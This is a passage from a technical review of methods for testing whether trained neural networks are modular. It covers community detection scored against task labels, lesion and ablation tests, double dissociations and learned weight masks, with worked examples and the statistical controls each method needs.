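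This links the clusters to parts of the input, which an n-cut can't do, but the link is weak. First-layer neurons connect directly to the pixels, so those with strong weights from the left half will tend both to cluster together and to correlate with the left half. The pictures don't show that the network relies on the left cluster to read the left digit.

Activity can be misleading because a neuron's activation can track a task closely even when the neuron contributes nothing to it. If we added a third hidden neuron to the six-neuron network that copies $x_1$ but has outgoing weights of zero, its activation would track task A's input perfectly, yet removing it would change neither output. In a network with a task cue, the cue usually feeds many hidden neurons directly, so some difference in activity between tasks is almost guaranteed.

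### Agreement with task labels

If every neuron has a task label, the analyst can measure how well the communities match the labels. Suppose six of a network's 12 hidden neurons are labeled A and six are labeled B. Without using the labels, an algorithm finds two communities, one with five A neurons and one B neuron, and the other with one A neuron and five B neurons. Ten of the 12 neurons, or 83%, are in the community where their label is the majority.

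That figure makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because the communities have no names and the analyst can match each one to whichever label fits better. Of the 924 ways to choose six neurons out of twelve, 74 would agree with the labels at least this well, so a random split would do so 8% of the time.

The adjusted Rand index, which Soligo and colleagues used to compare partitions, avoids the problem of names by counting pairs of neurons. Let *N* be the number of pairs, $P_1$ the number that share a label, $P_2$ the number that share a community, and *T* the number that share both. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, give a formula equivalent to

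$$\text{ARI}=\frac{T-P_1P_2/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_1+P_2)-P_1P_2/N}$$

where $P_1P_2/N$ is the value of *T* that chance would give. In the example there are 66 pairs, of which 30 share a label, 30 share a community and 20 share both. Chance would give 13.6, so

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{20-13.6}{30-13.6}\approx 0.39$$

The index is so much lower than 83% because each misplaced neuron is separated from the five others with its label and grouped with five that have a different one. Without the correction for chance, the index would be 0.70, the share of neuron pairs that either match in both label and community or differ in both.

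Warrens and van der Hoef show that large groups dominate the score, because the number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size. Suppose that 90 neurons serve task A, five serve B and five serve C, and that the algorithm recovers the A group but puts B and C together. The index is 0.98, although the partition doesn't distinguish B from C. An analyst interested in small modules should therefore report the agreement for each group separately.

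*Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) points out that the correction for chance also depends on how the random groupings are generated. The usual version keeps the group sizes and shuffles the neurons among the groups, regardless of layer. If the communities and the labels both follow the layers, the index will be high even if the communities are unrelated to the tasks. Shuffling neurons only within their layers would be a fairer comparison.

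A more basic difficulty is that the labels may not be the correct way to divide the network. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that a mismatch between labels and detected communities has at least four possible explanations. The labels may be irrelevant to the wiring, the labels and communities may reflect different aspects of it, the network may have no communities, or the algorithm may have failed. Their example is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions. Under a standard statistical model, the best division of the club into two groups separates leaders from followers, rather than the factions that researchers often treat as the correct answer. A neural network can likewise have one good partition by task and another by layer.

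Mismatches are also common in practice. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the output of popular algorithms with the labels in a collection of real networks and found poor agreement for every method. For hidden neurons, nobody knows the labels beforehand, so the analyst also has to derive them from activity or lesions. If the labels and the graph come from the same activations, they will partly agree for that reason alone.

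### Silencing a community

Lesioning a community tests whether the network needs it. Silencing $h_1$ in the original six-neuron network changes $y_1$ from $1.01x_1+0.2x_2$ to $0.01x_1+0.1x_2$, so task A is lost. It also changes $y_2$ from $0.2x_1+1.01x_2$ to $0.1x_1+x_2$, which slightly improves task B by reducing leakage from the other route.

A harmful lesion doesn't show that the community is specialised. *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (2026) describes a two-handed robot with a left and a right controller. The researchers weakened each controller separately, in steps, and compared the intact and damaged systems on the same trials with the same random motor noise to remove much of the chance variation. Completely lesioning either controller reduced success on both components of the task to nearly zero. The robot needed both controllers, so the researchers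 didn't treat the size of the damage as a measure of specialisation.

A lesion that does no harm also doesn't show that the community is unused. Suppose two neurons each detect whether $x_1$ is positive, and the output neuron turns on if at least one of them is active. Both detectors do task A's work, but silencing one doesn't affect the output unless the other is silenced too.

The tasks may also differ in how easily damage disrupts them. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on regular mappings, which follow a consistent rule, and irregular ones, which don't. Some items appeared 20 times as often as others. The network learned regular and frequent items sooner, and when he removed random connections, its performance on those items also lasted longest. Similarly, if task B is harder than task A or appears less often in training,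 almost any lesion may harm B more, so a community can look specialised for B when it isn't.

### What a lesion does to the rest of the network

Silencing neurons also changes the input to every neuron they feed. Bullinaria analyzes this effect in large networks where each neuron adds only a little to the next layer. If a random lesion leaves a fraction α of the neurons, the total input to a neuron in the next layer falls to about α times its normal value, as if every weight had shrunk by that factor. The remaining neurons may then receive inputs that they never received during training. Some of the damage can come from this change in input rather than from losing what the silenced neurons computed.

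An invented case makes the difference clear. A neuron *c* has an activation between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input, and the next neuron computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(c+x-5)$$

for values of *x* between 0 and 1. Setting *c* to zero makes *z* zero for every *x*, and the task is lost. Setting *c* to its average, 5, gives $z=x$ every time. The network needs *c* to supply a constant, but *c* carries no useful information about the input. A lesion that sets activations to zero can't distinguish these two kinds of need, whereas one that replaces them with their averages can.

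Replacing activations with their averages can give a neuron a value it never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 during task B and at 10 during task A would be set to its average of 5. Resampling instead replaces the activations with ones recorded on another, randomly chosen input. Taking the whole community's activations from the same input also keeps them consistent with one another. They can still conflict with the rest of the network, which is processing the original input, so resampling can itself affect the result.

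The result also depends on where the replacement activations come from. Activations from another trial of the same task remove the details of the current trial but keep any signal about which task is running, while activations from a different task can remove both. If only the second replacement hurts performance, the community probably carries the task signal rather than the details of the trial.

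The damage from a lesion also depends on its depth. Rinaldo et al. (2024), in *Left/Right Brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics*, tested motor-control networks with two halves joined by a bridge. Shallow lesions did much more harm than deep ones. They attribute this to healthy neurons in the damaged half, which can still send useful signals to the intact half after a deep lesion. Lesioning two communities at different depths may therefore cause different amounts of damage for reasons unrelated to their functions.

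### Keeping only the community

The opposite test removes everything outside the community and checks whether the community can still perform the task. In the original six-neuron network, task A's route ($x_1$, $h_1$ and $y_1$) is sufficient for task A. Keeping only these three neurons gives $y_1=x_1$, which is more accurate than the intact network's output.

Each of the two redundant detectors above is sufficient but not necessary. A memory that two tasks share may be necessary for both without being sufficient for either, because each task also needs some way to turn the remembered stimulus into a response.

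Keeping only one community is also a much larger intervention than silencing it. If the community is a tenth of the network, the test removes the other nine tenths, so a failure may mean only that the surviving neurons have lost their normal inputs. A success is more informative, but how informative it is depends on the community's size, because the whole network is always sufficient and a large enough random part may be too. Learned masks automate the search for a sufficient part, which makes a comparison with chance even more important.

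Retraining weakens the test further. When Rinaldo et al. removed the bridge between the two halves, the network regained most of its performance on a reaching task after more training. They suggest that the dominant half alone is sufficient for that task. The recovery shows that this half can learn to perform the task alone, but not that it did so before the bridge was removed.

### Double dissociation

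A double dissociation requires two lesions with opposite effects. Saha and colleagues apply the test to subspaces and call it the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience, because it shows that two functions depend on separable machinery and don't merely activate different neurons.

Suppose an intact network scores 98% on task A and 97% on task B, where guessing would score about 50%. These two invented tables give its accuracy after lesions to two communities.

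| A double dissociation | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 silenced | 52% | 95% |
| Community 2 silenced | 96% | 55% |

| A community that matters for everything | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 silenced | 54% | 51% |
| Community 2 silenced | 96% | 95% |

In the upper table, silencing community 1 lowers the score on task A by 46 points and on task B by only 2, while silencing community 2 lowers the score on task A by 2 points and on task B by 42. In the lower table, silencing community 1 lowers the score on task A by 44 points, but also lowers the score on task B by 46. Someone who tested only task A would get almost the same result from both networks.

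But opposite differences aren't enough. Suppose a light lesion leaves task A at 70% and task B at 90%, and a heavy lesion leaves them at 60% and 30%. The light lesion hurts A more and the heavy one hurts B more, but both tasks are worse after the heavy lesion. Bullinaria calls this pattern a resource artefact. It can arise in a single shared system if the two tasks decline at different rates as the damage grows. To be convincing, the results must also show that each task is worse after the lesion to its own community than after the lesion to the other.

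With 12 communities there are 66 possible pairs, and the clearest dissociation among them will probably be partly due to chance. The analyst should therefore choose the pair on one set of examples and measure the dissociation on another, which shouldn't have been used to build the graph either. In their lesion experiments, Hod and colleagues tested accuracy on images they hadn't used to build their activation graphs.

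### Importance and coherence in image classifiers

Hod and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to compare communities with chance. Their networks performed only one task, image classification, so the experiments concern specialisation within a task. The networks ranged from small ones trained on handwritten digits to large ones trained on ImageNet photographs. They partitioned each network in four ways, using either weights or activation correlations, and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. They divided the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet ones into 32.

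They then split any cluster that spanned several layers into one piece per layer. For each piece, they drew 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer. This controls for the effects of lesion size and layer on the damage, but lesioning a piece whose neurons have unusually large weights could still do more damage than lesioning a random group.

A piece is *important* if silencing it lowers accuracy more than silencing random groups does. It is *coherent* if its neurons respond to related things, which Hod and colleagues measured in three ways:

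- They calculated the accuracy drop for each class of image and took the difference between the largest drop and the smallest. A large difference would mean that the piece matters more for some classes than others.
- They used an algorithm to generate an image that activates the whole piece as strongly as possible, and recorded how strong the activation was. If one image can excite every neuron in a piece, those neurons probably detect related features.
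- They gave that image to the network and measured how confidently it favoured particular classes.

To combine the results, they ranked each piece against its 19 random groups and converted the rank to a number *p*, with low values for the most important or coherent pieces. The Fisher statistic for *n* pieces is

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

With 20 possible ranks, *p* runs from 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05. If every rank is equally likely, the average of −ln *p* is 0.98. A larger average means that more pieces rank near the top than expected by chance. The maximum for a network is 3.69, which it reaches if every piece ranks above all its random groups.

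The effect measure compares sizes instead of ranks. If $x_i$ is a piece's score and $\mu_i$ is the average score of its random groups, the measure is

$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2x_i}{x_i+\mu_i}$$

It runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference on average. A value of 1.05 means pieces score about 10% higher than random groups.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree because the logarithm gives top ranks far more influence than bottom ones. A piece in first place contributes 3.69 to the sum, and one in last place contributes 0.03. In an invented example, 40% of the pieces come first, with scores 1.5 times the random average, and 60% come last, with scores half the random average. The Fisher statistic is 1.49, well above chance, but the effect measure is 0.88, below 1. The partition contains some unusually important pieces, but its typical piece is less important than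 a random group.

The table gives the range of results over the four partitions. It omits the confidence measure, which rarely differed significantly from chance. A dash means that Hod and colleagues did not report that result.

| Network and data | Importance: *F* | Importance: *E* | Class differences: *F* | Class differences: *E* | Visualisation: *F* | Visualisation: *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
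| Perceptron, digits | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.91–1.03 | 0.65–0.70 | 1.21–1.36 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.70–0.94 | 0.53–0.64 | 1.02–1.10 | 0.93–1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.97–2.12 | 0.41–0.70 | 1.00–2.67 | 0.87–1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.49–0.70 | 0.79–0.88 | 1.72–1.90 | 1.04–1.08 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | – | – | 1.87–2.23 | 1.05–1.10 |
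| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–1.13 | 0.96–0.98 | – | – |

For importance, the Fisher statistic was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations of network and partition, but the effect measure was above 1 in only seven. Clustering therefore finds highly important pieces more often than chance, even though the typical piece often isn't especially important. The pieces were also coherent in the visualisations, where the Fisher statistic was above chance in all 20 combinations, though most effects were small.

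The pieces were almost never specialised by class. The effect measure for class differences was below 1 every time, meaning that lesioning a piece usually affected the classes more evenly than lesioning a random group. In VGG-16, lesioning the pieces did more damage than lesioning random groups, but the damage was still spread more evenly across classes. This makes sense if communities perform sub-functions that many classes share, such as detecting a texture. It is also a reason to be cautious about expecting one community per task.

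Another explanation is that the clusters are just sets of redundant neurons, which would respond alike and might be important together without forming an interesting module. Hod and colleagues address this by noting that partitions made from activations should find redundant neurons more easily, yet those made from the weights alone did about as well. They also trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without the techniques that encourage redundancy. The effect measure for importance rose for all four partitions, from 0.68–0.96 to 0.99–1.05, although the Fisher statistic fell for the two made from weights. The visualisation results for these networks match the lesion results almost digit for digit, which looks like a copying error, so only the lesion results count as evidence here.

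Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying. That seems right, because a high importance score shows that a group matters but not what it computes.

### Double dissociations without modules

Psychologists debated lesions in neural networks long before interpretability researchers used them. They wanted to know whether a double dissociation in patients with brain damage proves that the mind has separate modules. The best-known challenge to this inference is David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), which used a connectionist model (a neural network that models a mental process).

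Plaut was trying to explain the opposite difficulties of two patients with reading disorders. Bullinaria reports that one could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although such modules would be the usual explanation. It learned to pronounce 40 words by turning their letters into a pattern over 98 features of meaning, and then turning that pattern into sounds. A set of "clean-up" neurons exchanged signals with the meaning neurons and corrected patterns that were slightly wrong.

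Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up neurons mainly impaired performance on concrete words. This happened because the network used the clean-up neurons more for concrete words, which had more features of meaning, and depended more on the direct route for abstract words. Both parts of the network served both kinds of word, but to different degrees.

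A double dissociation can also arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a network with one hidden layer to form English plurals and past tenses. They then made 1,065 damaged copies of it, each missing a different random 3% of its connections. Most copies did moderately worse on every kind of word, but a few still did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and a few did the opposite. An investigator who saw only one copy of each of these two kinds would find a double dissociation. Extreme scores were especially likely for irregular nouns because there were only 26 of them. The intact network got 20 right, so losing a single word lowered the score by 5% of its normal level.

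Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated Plaut's experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. Damage between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level some copies were worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning neurons harmed concrete words more in nearly every copy. Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of word as a deficit, however small, so random variation alone would be expected to produce some reversals. It is a less likely explanation for the consistent effect of the second lesion, which they describe as a partial modularity that emerged in training.

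Some of these results depend on the size of the network. Bullinaria argues that in a small network a single neuron can have such a large effect that it acts as a module. In his simulations, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total when there were 30 hidden neurons, but very few were when there were 100. He reports that apparent double dissociations in small networks turn into single dissociations as the networks grow, and recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task requires. This is relevant to work on multi-task networks, where researchers often choose small networks because they're easier to study.

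Even so, he produced a double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden neurons and no modules. He made the irregular items about 30 times as frequent as the regular ones, which nearly balanced the advantages of frequency and regularity. Light damage then harmed mostly regular items, and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. Increasing the damage in steps reveals that this dissociation does not come from modules, because its direction reverses as the same type of lesion grows. If a community serves only task A, silencing a quarter, a half and then all of it should make A steadily worse and leave B nearly unharmed throughout.

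Researchers who study artificial networks can deal with chance much better than neurologists can, because they can damage the same network thousands of times and choose each lesion before seeing its effects. Juola and Plunkett's dissociations came from the extremes of 1,065 random lesions. A community that a clustering algorithm has already picked out is a single lesion, and the analyst can compare it with random groups of the same size from the same layers. For each lesion, the analyst subtracts the accuracy lost on task B from the accuracy lost on task A. If A is simply more fragile, the random groups will also show a positive difference, and the community's difference has to exceed theirs. Nineteen random groups are few, since a community no different from them would still beat them all one time in 20.

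Fresh test examples protect against a lucky choice of examples, but they can't replace these controls, because a random lesion that happens to spare task A may still spare it on new inputs. Repeating the whole procedure on several networks trained from different starting weights is a better check against a lucky lesion.

None of this fully answers Plaut, because his two lesions had opposite effects on average and he could explain why. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two damaged places modules. The psychologist Nick Chater goes further and denies that double dissociation is, in general, a reliable way to reveal cognitive structure. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* supports him with a simple electrical system whose parts the researchers damaged one by one. It argues that even when a system has modules, double dissociations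 typically won't reveal them.

A well-controlled double dissociation in a trained network can reasonably be read as showing that two tasks depend unequally on two parts of the network. It doesn't show that each part is dedicated to one task, or that the parts work independently. In the invented table above, community 2 could contain a mechanism that both tasks use but that task A can manage without. Ruling that out would also require a sufficiency test and a closer look at what the community computes.

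## Finding a task's subnetwork with learned masks

An analyst can start from a task, instead of from clusters of neurons, and ask which weights the trained network needs for it. Csordás and colleagues find these weights by learning a mask, a pattern of zeros and ones that keeps some weights and removes the others. The weights that remain are the task's subnetwork.

### How to train a mask

The analyst trains the network on all its tasks, freezes the weights, and chooses a target task, usually a subset of the original training examples, such as the additions alone. A network with *N* weights has $2^N$ possible masks, too many to try, so Csordás and colleagues search for a good one by gradient descent, the same kind of method that trained the weights.

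Gradual adjustment needs a quantity that can change by small amounts, and a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. Each weight $w_i$ therefore gets an adjustable number $l_i$, called a logit, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

$$p_i=\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Every $p_i$ starts at 0.9. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random value for each weight from a formula known as the Gumbel-sigmoid:

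$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant set to 1. The random term falls below $l_i$ with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, so $s_i$ exceeds 0.5 with probability $p_i$.

The value $s_i$ still lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Multiplying weights by such fractions would rescale them and could change what the network computes, so the algorithm rounds:

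$$b_i=\big[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i\big]_{\text{stop}}+s_i,\qquad w_i'=b_i\,w_i$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}$ is 1 if $s_i$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The two copies of $s_i$ cancel, so $b_i$ is $s_i$ rounded to 0 or 1. But rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the algorithm couldn't use that slope to adjust $l_i$. It therefore uses an approximation called the straight-through estimator, which treats the part in brackets as a constant when calculating slopes and adjusts $l_i$ as if the network had used $s_i$ directly.

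The algorithm minimises the error on the target task plus a penalty, $\alpha\sum_i l_i$. The penalty pushes every logit down equally, while the error term pushes up the logits of weights that the task needs. The final mask keeps each weight with $p_i>0.5$. Most probabilities finish close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

The choice of α matters more. If it's too small, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, and two tasks appear to share more weights than they do. If it's too large, the mask removes weights the task needs. Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full set of tasks, raise α until accuracy starts to fall, and then lower it slightly until accuracy is back above, say, 95% of the original. When they tried a wide range of α on the addition and multiplication tasks, the amount of sharing wasn't very sensitive to the exact value.

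Later studies vary this method. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) stretches the random value slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips it, so that it can be exactly 0 or 1 without rounding. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) multiply each weight by a deterministic sigmoid that grows steeper during training until it is almost a step function. Shi and colleagues select weights by silencing them one at a time instead of learning a mask.

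### Shared neurons without shared weights

Masking weights can separate tasks that lesioning neurons can't. In the rewired six-neuron network, where $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_1-x_2$, both tasks need both hidden neurons, but the network can do task A with just four weights, the two that leave $x_1$ and the two that enter $y_1$. With only these, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal $x_1$, and $y_1=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_1=x_1$. The network can do task B with the other four weights, so the tasks share both hidden neurons but no weights.

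Csordás and colleagues mask weights because of cases like the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The current input and the stored state can both operate the same gate, but through different weights.

They measure the overlap between two subnetworks *A* and *B* in two ways, intersection over union (IoU) and intersection over minimum (IoMin):

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{IoMin}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

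Suppose task A uses 100 weights, task B uses 380, and they share 60. Together they use 420 distinct weights, so the IoU is 60/420 ≈ 0.14, while the IoMin is 60/100 = 0.60. Even if task B used all 100 of task A's weights, the IoU would be only 0.26. The IoMin would be 1, as it is whenever one subnetwork lies inside the other.

Overlap should also be compared with chance. Two random masks that keep fractions *p* and *q* of the weights have an expected IoU of about $pq/(p+q-pq)$. That is 0.33 if both keep half the weights and 0.03 if both keep a twentieth, so small subnetworks chosen at random barely overlap. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) use the same measures on language models, and the second paper tests its overlaps against shuffled task labels.

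Csordás and colleagues mostly avoid drawing conclusions from overlap alone, because nobody knows how much sharing to expect. They prefer to invert the mask, which removes only the task's subnetwork, and then test what the remaining network can do.

### Adding, multiplying and adding twice

They use two arithmetic set-ups to test two properties of a modular network. To test specialisation (different weights for different functions), they use a network that adds and multiplies with shared inputs and outputs. To test reuse (the same weights for the same function), they use a network that performs two additions with separate inputs and outputs.

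On addition and multiplication, the two subnetworks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the outer layers might contain a switch that selects the operation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could not exceed 0.26 even if multiplication used every addition weight. The subnetworks were somewhat specialised, but a low IoU here overstates how much.

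The masked networks failed in different ways when cued for the other operation. A feedforward network with the addition mask added the numbers even when cued to multiply. An LSTM tended to give an answer that was neither the sum nor the product, as if its two operations were more entangled.

A feedforward network can't pass two pairs of numbers through a single adder at the same time, so for the double-addition test the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other inputs to zero. They tested the LSTM both with the pairs together and with one pair after the other. The two subnetworks shared few weights in every version, although both performed the same operation on the same range of numbers.

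The table shows average accuracy after removing one task's subnetwork. The intact networks scored about 100% on everything, and guessing would score 1%. The LSTM in the table's lower half received both pairs together.

| Tasks | Network | Subnetwork removed | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| | | multiplication | 20% | 17% |
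| | LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| | | multiplication | 1% | 2% |
| Pair 1, pair 2 | Feedforward | pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| | | pair 2 | 92% | 21% |
| | LSTM | pair 1 | 2% | 100% |
| | | pair 2 | 99% | 2% |

The two identical additions show a clear double dissociation, but the two different operations don't. An engineer would design roughly the opposite. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

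Part of that dissociation is unavoidable, because pair 1's subnetwork has to include the weights from pair 1's inputs, so removing it disconnects pair 1 from the network. To check the hidden layers separately, they kept the input and output weights that the full task needs and removed only one pair's hidden weights. In the feedforward network, removing pair 1's hidden weights left pair 1 at 7% and pair 2 at 62%. In the LSTM, the figures were 16% and 97%. The separation therefore extends into the hidden layers, though in the feedforward network pair 2 also performed worse.

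In a third version, Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers completely unmasked and removed one pair's hidden weights, but both pairs still scored around 90%. The network seems to contain several subnetworks that can each do the addition, and the mask had found one of them. That subnetwork is sufficient for the task but not necessary when the outer layers are intact. They say they don't know why this happens.

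They also checked that their method can detect reuse. They copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the hidden layers could no longer process the two pairs differently. The masks then shared almost all their hidden weights, as expected.

They explain the lack of reuse by saying that routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for both pairs, the network has to bring numbers from different inputs into the same form, using the same kind of weights that perform the addition. Sharing also depends on network size, since networks too small to learn a task well tend to share more weights. When there is room for two adders, ordinary training doesn't reward using only one.

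### Permuted digits, commands and image classes

In a second test of reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on eleven tasks in turn. Each task was to recognise MNIST digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different fixed way. Only the first layer has to undo the shuffle, so a network could in principle reuse all its later layers. The researchers trained the weights and the mask together on each task, froze the later-layer weights that the mask kept, and gave the next task a fresh first layer. New tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones as long as free weights remained. Sharing rose once a layer was full, first in the small output layer. It also rose in the later layers when the researchers gave the old weights a higher starting probability than the new ones, so the network could reuse more weights than it did by default.

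They next used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into sequences of moves. They trained networks on the full range of commands, and the intact networks could handle all of them. Then they trained masks on restricted sets, including one in which "jump" only appears alone. The masked networks did much worse on the combinations missing from those sets, and one mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for the move JUMP. Networks with masks trained on easy mathematics problems also did worse on hard problems that follow the same rules. From these results, they inferred that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules.

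That inference seems too strong for SCAN. A network with a general mechanism for "twice" would still need a connection that carries "jump" to that mechanism. If "jump" only appears alone during mask training, the penalty will remove that connection, and the rule-based network will fail too. Lepori and colleagues also point out that the study never searched for a subnetwork that performs a rule such as repetition.

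Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 photographs with one of the ten classes left out. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%. In the much deeper ResNet-110, the drop was close to 100% for some classes, and accuracy on the other classes changed little. When airplanes were left out, the network misclassified them as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found that silencing a community almost never singled out a class. One reason may be that they found communities by clustering, which doesn't look for class-specific parts as these masks do. Another is that training a mask without airplanes lowers the error by making the answer "airplane" less likely, so some of the accuracy drop may come from the mask training.

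### Masks on untrained networks

That last worry applies to the whole method. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes masks on untrained networks with random weights. Such a network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance, but a well-chosen mask raises its accuracy far above that without training the weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that masks of this kind reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10, and that its own improved method matched an ordinary trained network. In *Slot Machines* (2021), a subnetwork of an untrained ResNet-50 did as well on ImageNet as a smaller, trained ResNet-34.

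For example, suppose a task requires $y=0.5x$, and five parallel routes lead from *x* to *y* with random weights 0.83, −0.41, 0.26, −0.19 and 0.12. Keeping the first four gives $y=0.49x$. Five routes offer 32 combinations and twenty offer over a million, so in a large network some combination will come close to almost any target. Learning a mask that performs the task may therefore create the function instead of finding one the network already had.

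Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks have already been trained to do each target task, so the easiest subnetwork to find should be the one the network already uses. They tested this by applying a mask to only the early layers or only the late ones. If the masked half had started computing something new, the unmasked half shouldn't be able to use the result. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was when they masked the early layers of the largest feedforward network on double addition. They suspect that this network combines several parallel routes and that the mask cut some of them halfway, which would fit the 90% scores after the hidden-layer removals.

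They also trained pairs of masks independently for the same task, recognising two CIFAR-10 classes, and found an average IoU of 93%. This shows that the search is repeatable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a repeatable search could also find the same mask twice in an untrained network.

A more direct control is to train masks on untrained networks as well and compare the results. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) does this with a pretrained model and copies whose weights are partly or wholly reset to random values. A good method should succeed on the original and fail on the copies. The paper also measures how many bits are needed to store the mask, and varies this number by making groups of weights share one entry. A mask with a million separate entries can store a lot of information about a task, so high accuracy is more convincing when the mask has only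 a few. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several other kinds of interpretability method, even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of random networks.

### Inverted masks and random networks together

Lepori and colleagues combined both controls. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three images show one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. They trained a mask for one of the two conditions, say "inside", and tested the subnetwork on two sets of images. In one set the odd image broke only the "inside" condition, and in the other it broke only the "contact" condition. If "inside" has its own subnetwork, that subnetwork should do better on the first set, and the network without it should do better on the second.

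They used three such rules, built from "inside", "contact" and the number of shapes, in ResNet50 and a wider version of it. They also tested two kinds of grammatical agreement in a small language model, BERT-Small. This gave 16 combinations of network, rule and condition. In all 16, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own condition. When they removed the subnetwork, the difference was significant in only eight. In ResNet50, for example, "contact" seemed to have its own subnetwork when paired with number, while number was more spread out.

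Finding a subnetwork that can do the task is weak evidence of a task-specific module, because masks learned on untrained networks with random weights also produced subnetworks that did better on their own condition. For ResNet50, the subnetwork results didn't differ significantly between trained and untrained networks in any of six comparisons. The results of removing the subnetwork did differ significantly in three of the six, and in all four comparisons for BERT-Small. Conclusions should therefore depend mostly on how the network performs without the subnetwork.

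Even the removal results probably look somewhat better than they should. For each trained network and condition, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings for mask training and kept the one that gave the largest difference after removal on a validation set. They then reused those settings for the random networks instead of searching again, so only the trained networks had settings selected for modular-looking results.

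They also measured overlap in one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and number. Three masks for "inside" had an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, and three for number had IoUs between 0.13 and 0.52. Masks for different conditions had an IoU of only 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and up to 0.32 in the final ones. They take these low figures as further evidence of modularity. However, the masks kept roughly 27% and 15% of the weights, and two random masks of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11. The overlap in the convolutional layers is therefore close to chance, which is compatible with separate subnetworks but doesn't show that training pushed them apart. The agreement among masks for the same condition is much stronger evidence, since three random masks would almost never coincide.

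### Stricter tests and a recent multi-task study

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises another objection. If the removed weights don't matter, removing only some of them, or weakening them, should also be harmless. The paper argues that learned masks are very unlikely to pass this test, because they are trained only with the weights completely removed.

The rewired six-neuron network fails it. Task A's mask removes both weights from $x_2$, and $y_1$ stays exactly right. But if we remove only the weight from $x_2$ to $h_2$, $y_1$ becomes $x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. In the full network, the two contributions from $x_2$ cancel each other at $y_1$. The mask deletes both, so the masked network does task A in a simpler way than the full network does.

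Average accuracy can hide other changes in a network's behavior. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) focus on inputs near a classifier's decision boundary, where a small change in the input switches the predicted class. They require the parts together to agree with the original network on nearly all such inputs. Each part must also be smaller than the whole network and overlap little with the others, since otherwise an analyst could pass the test by using the entire network as every part. Language transformers mostly met these requirements, but image models often failed.

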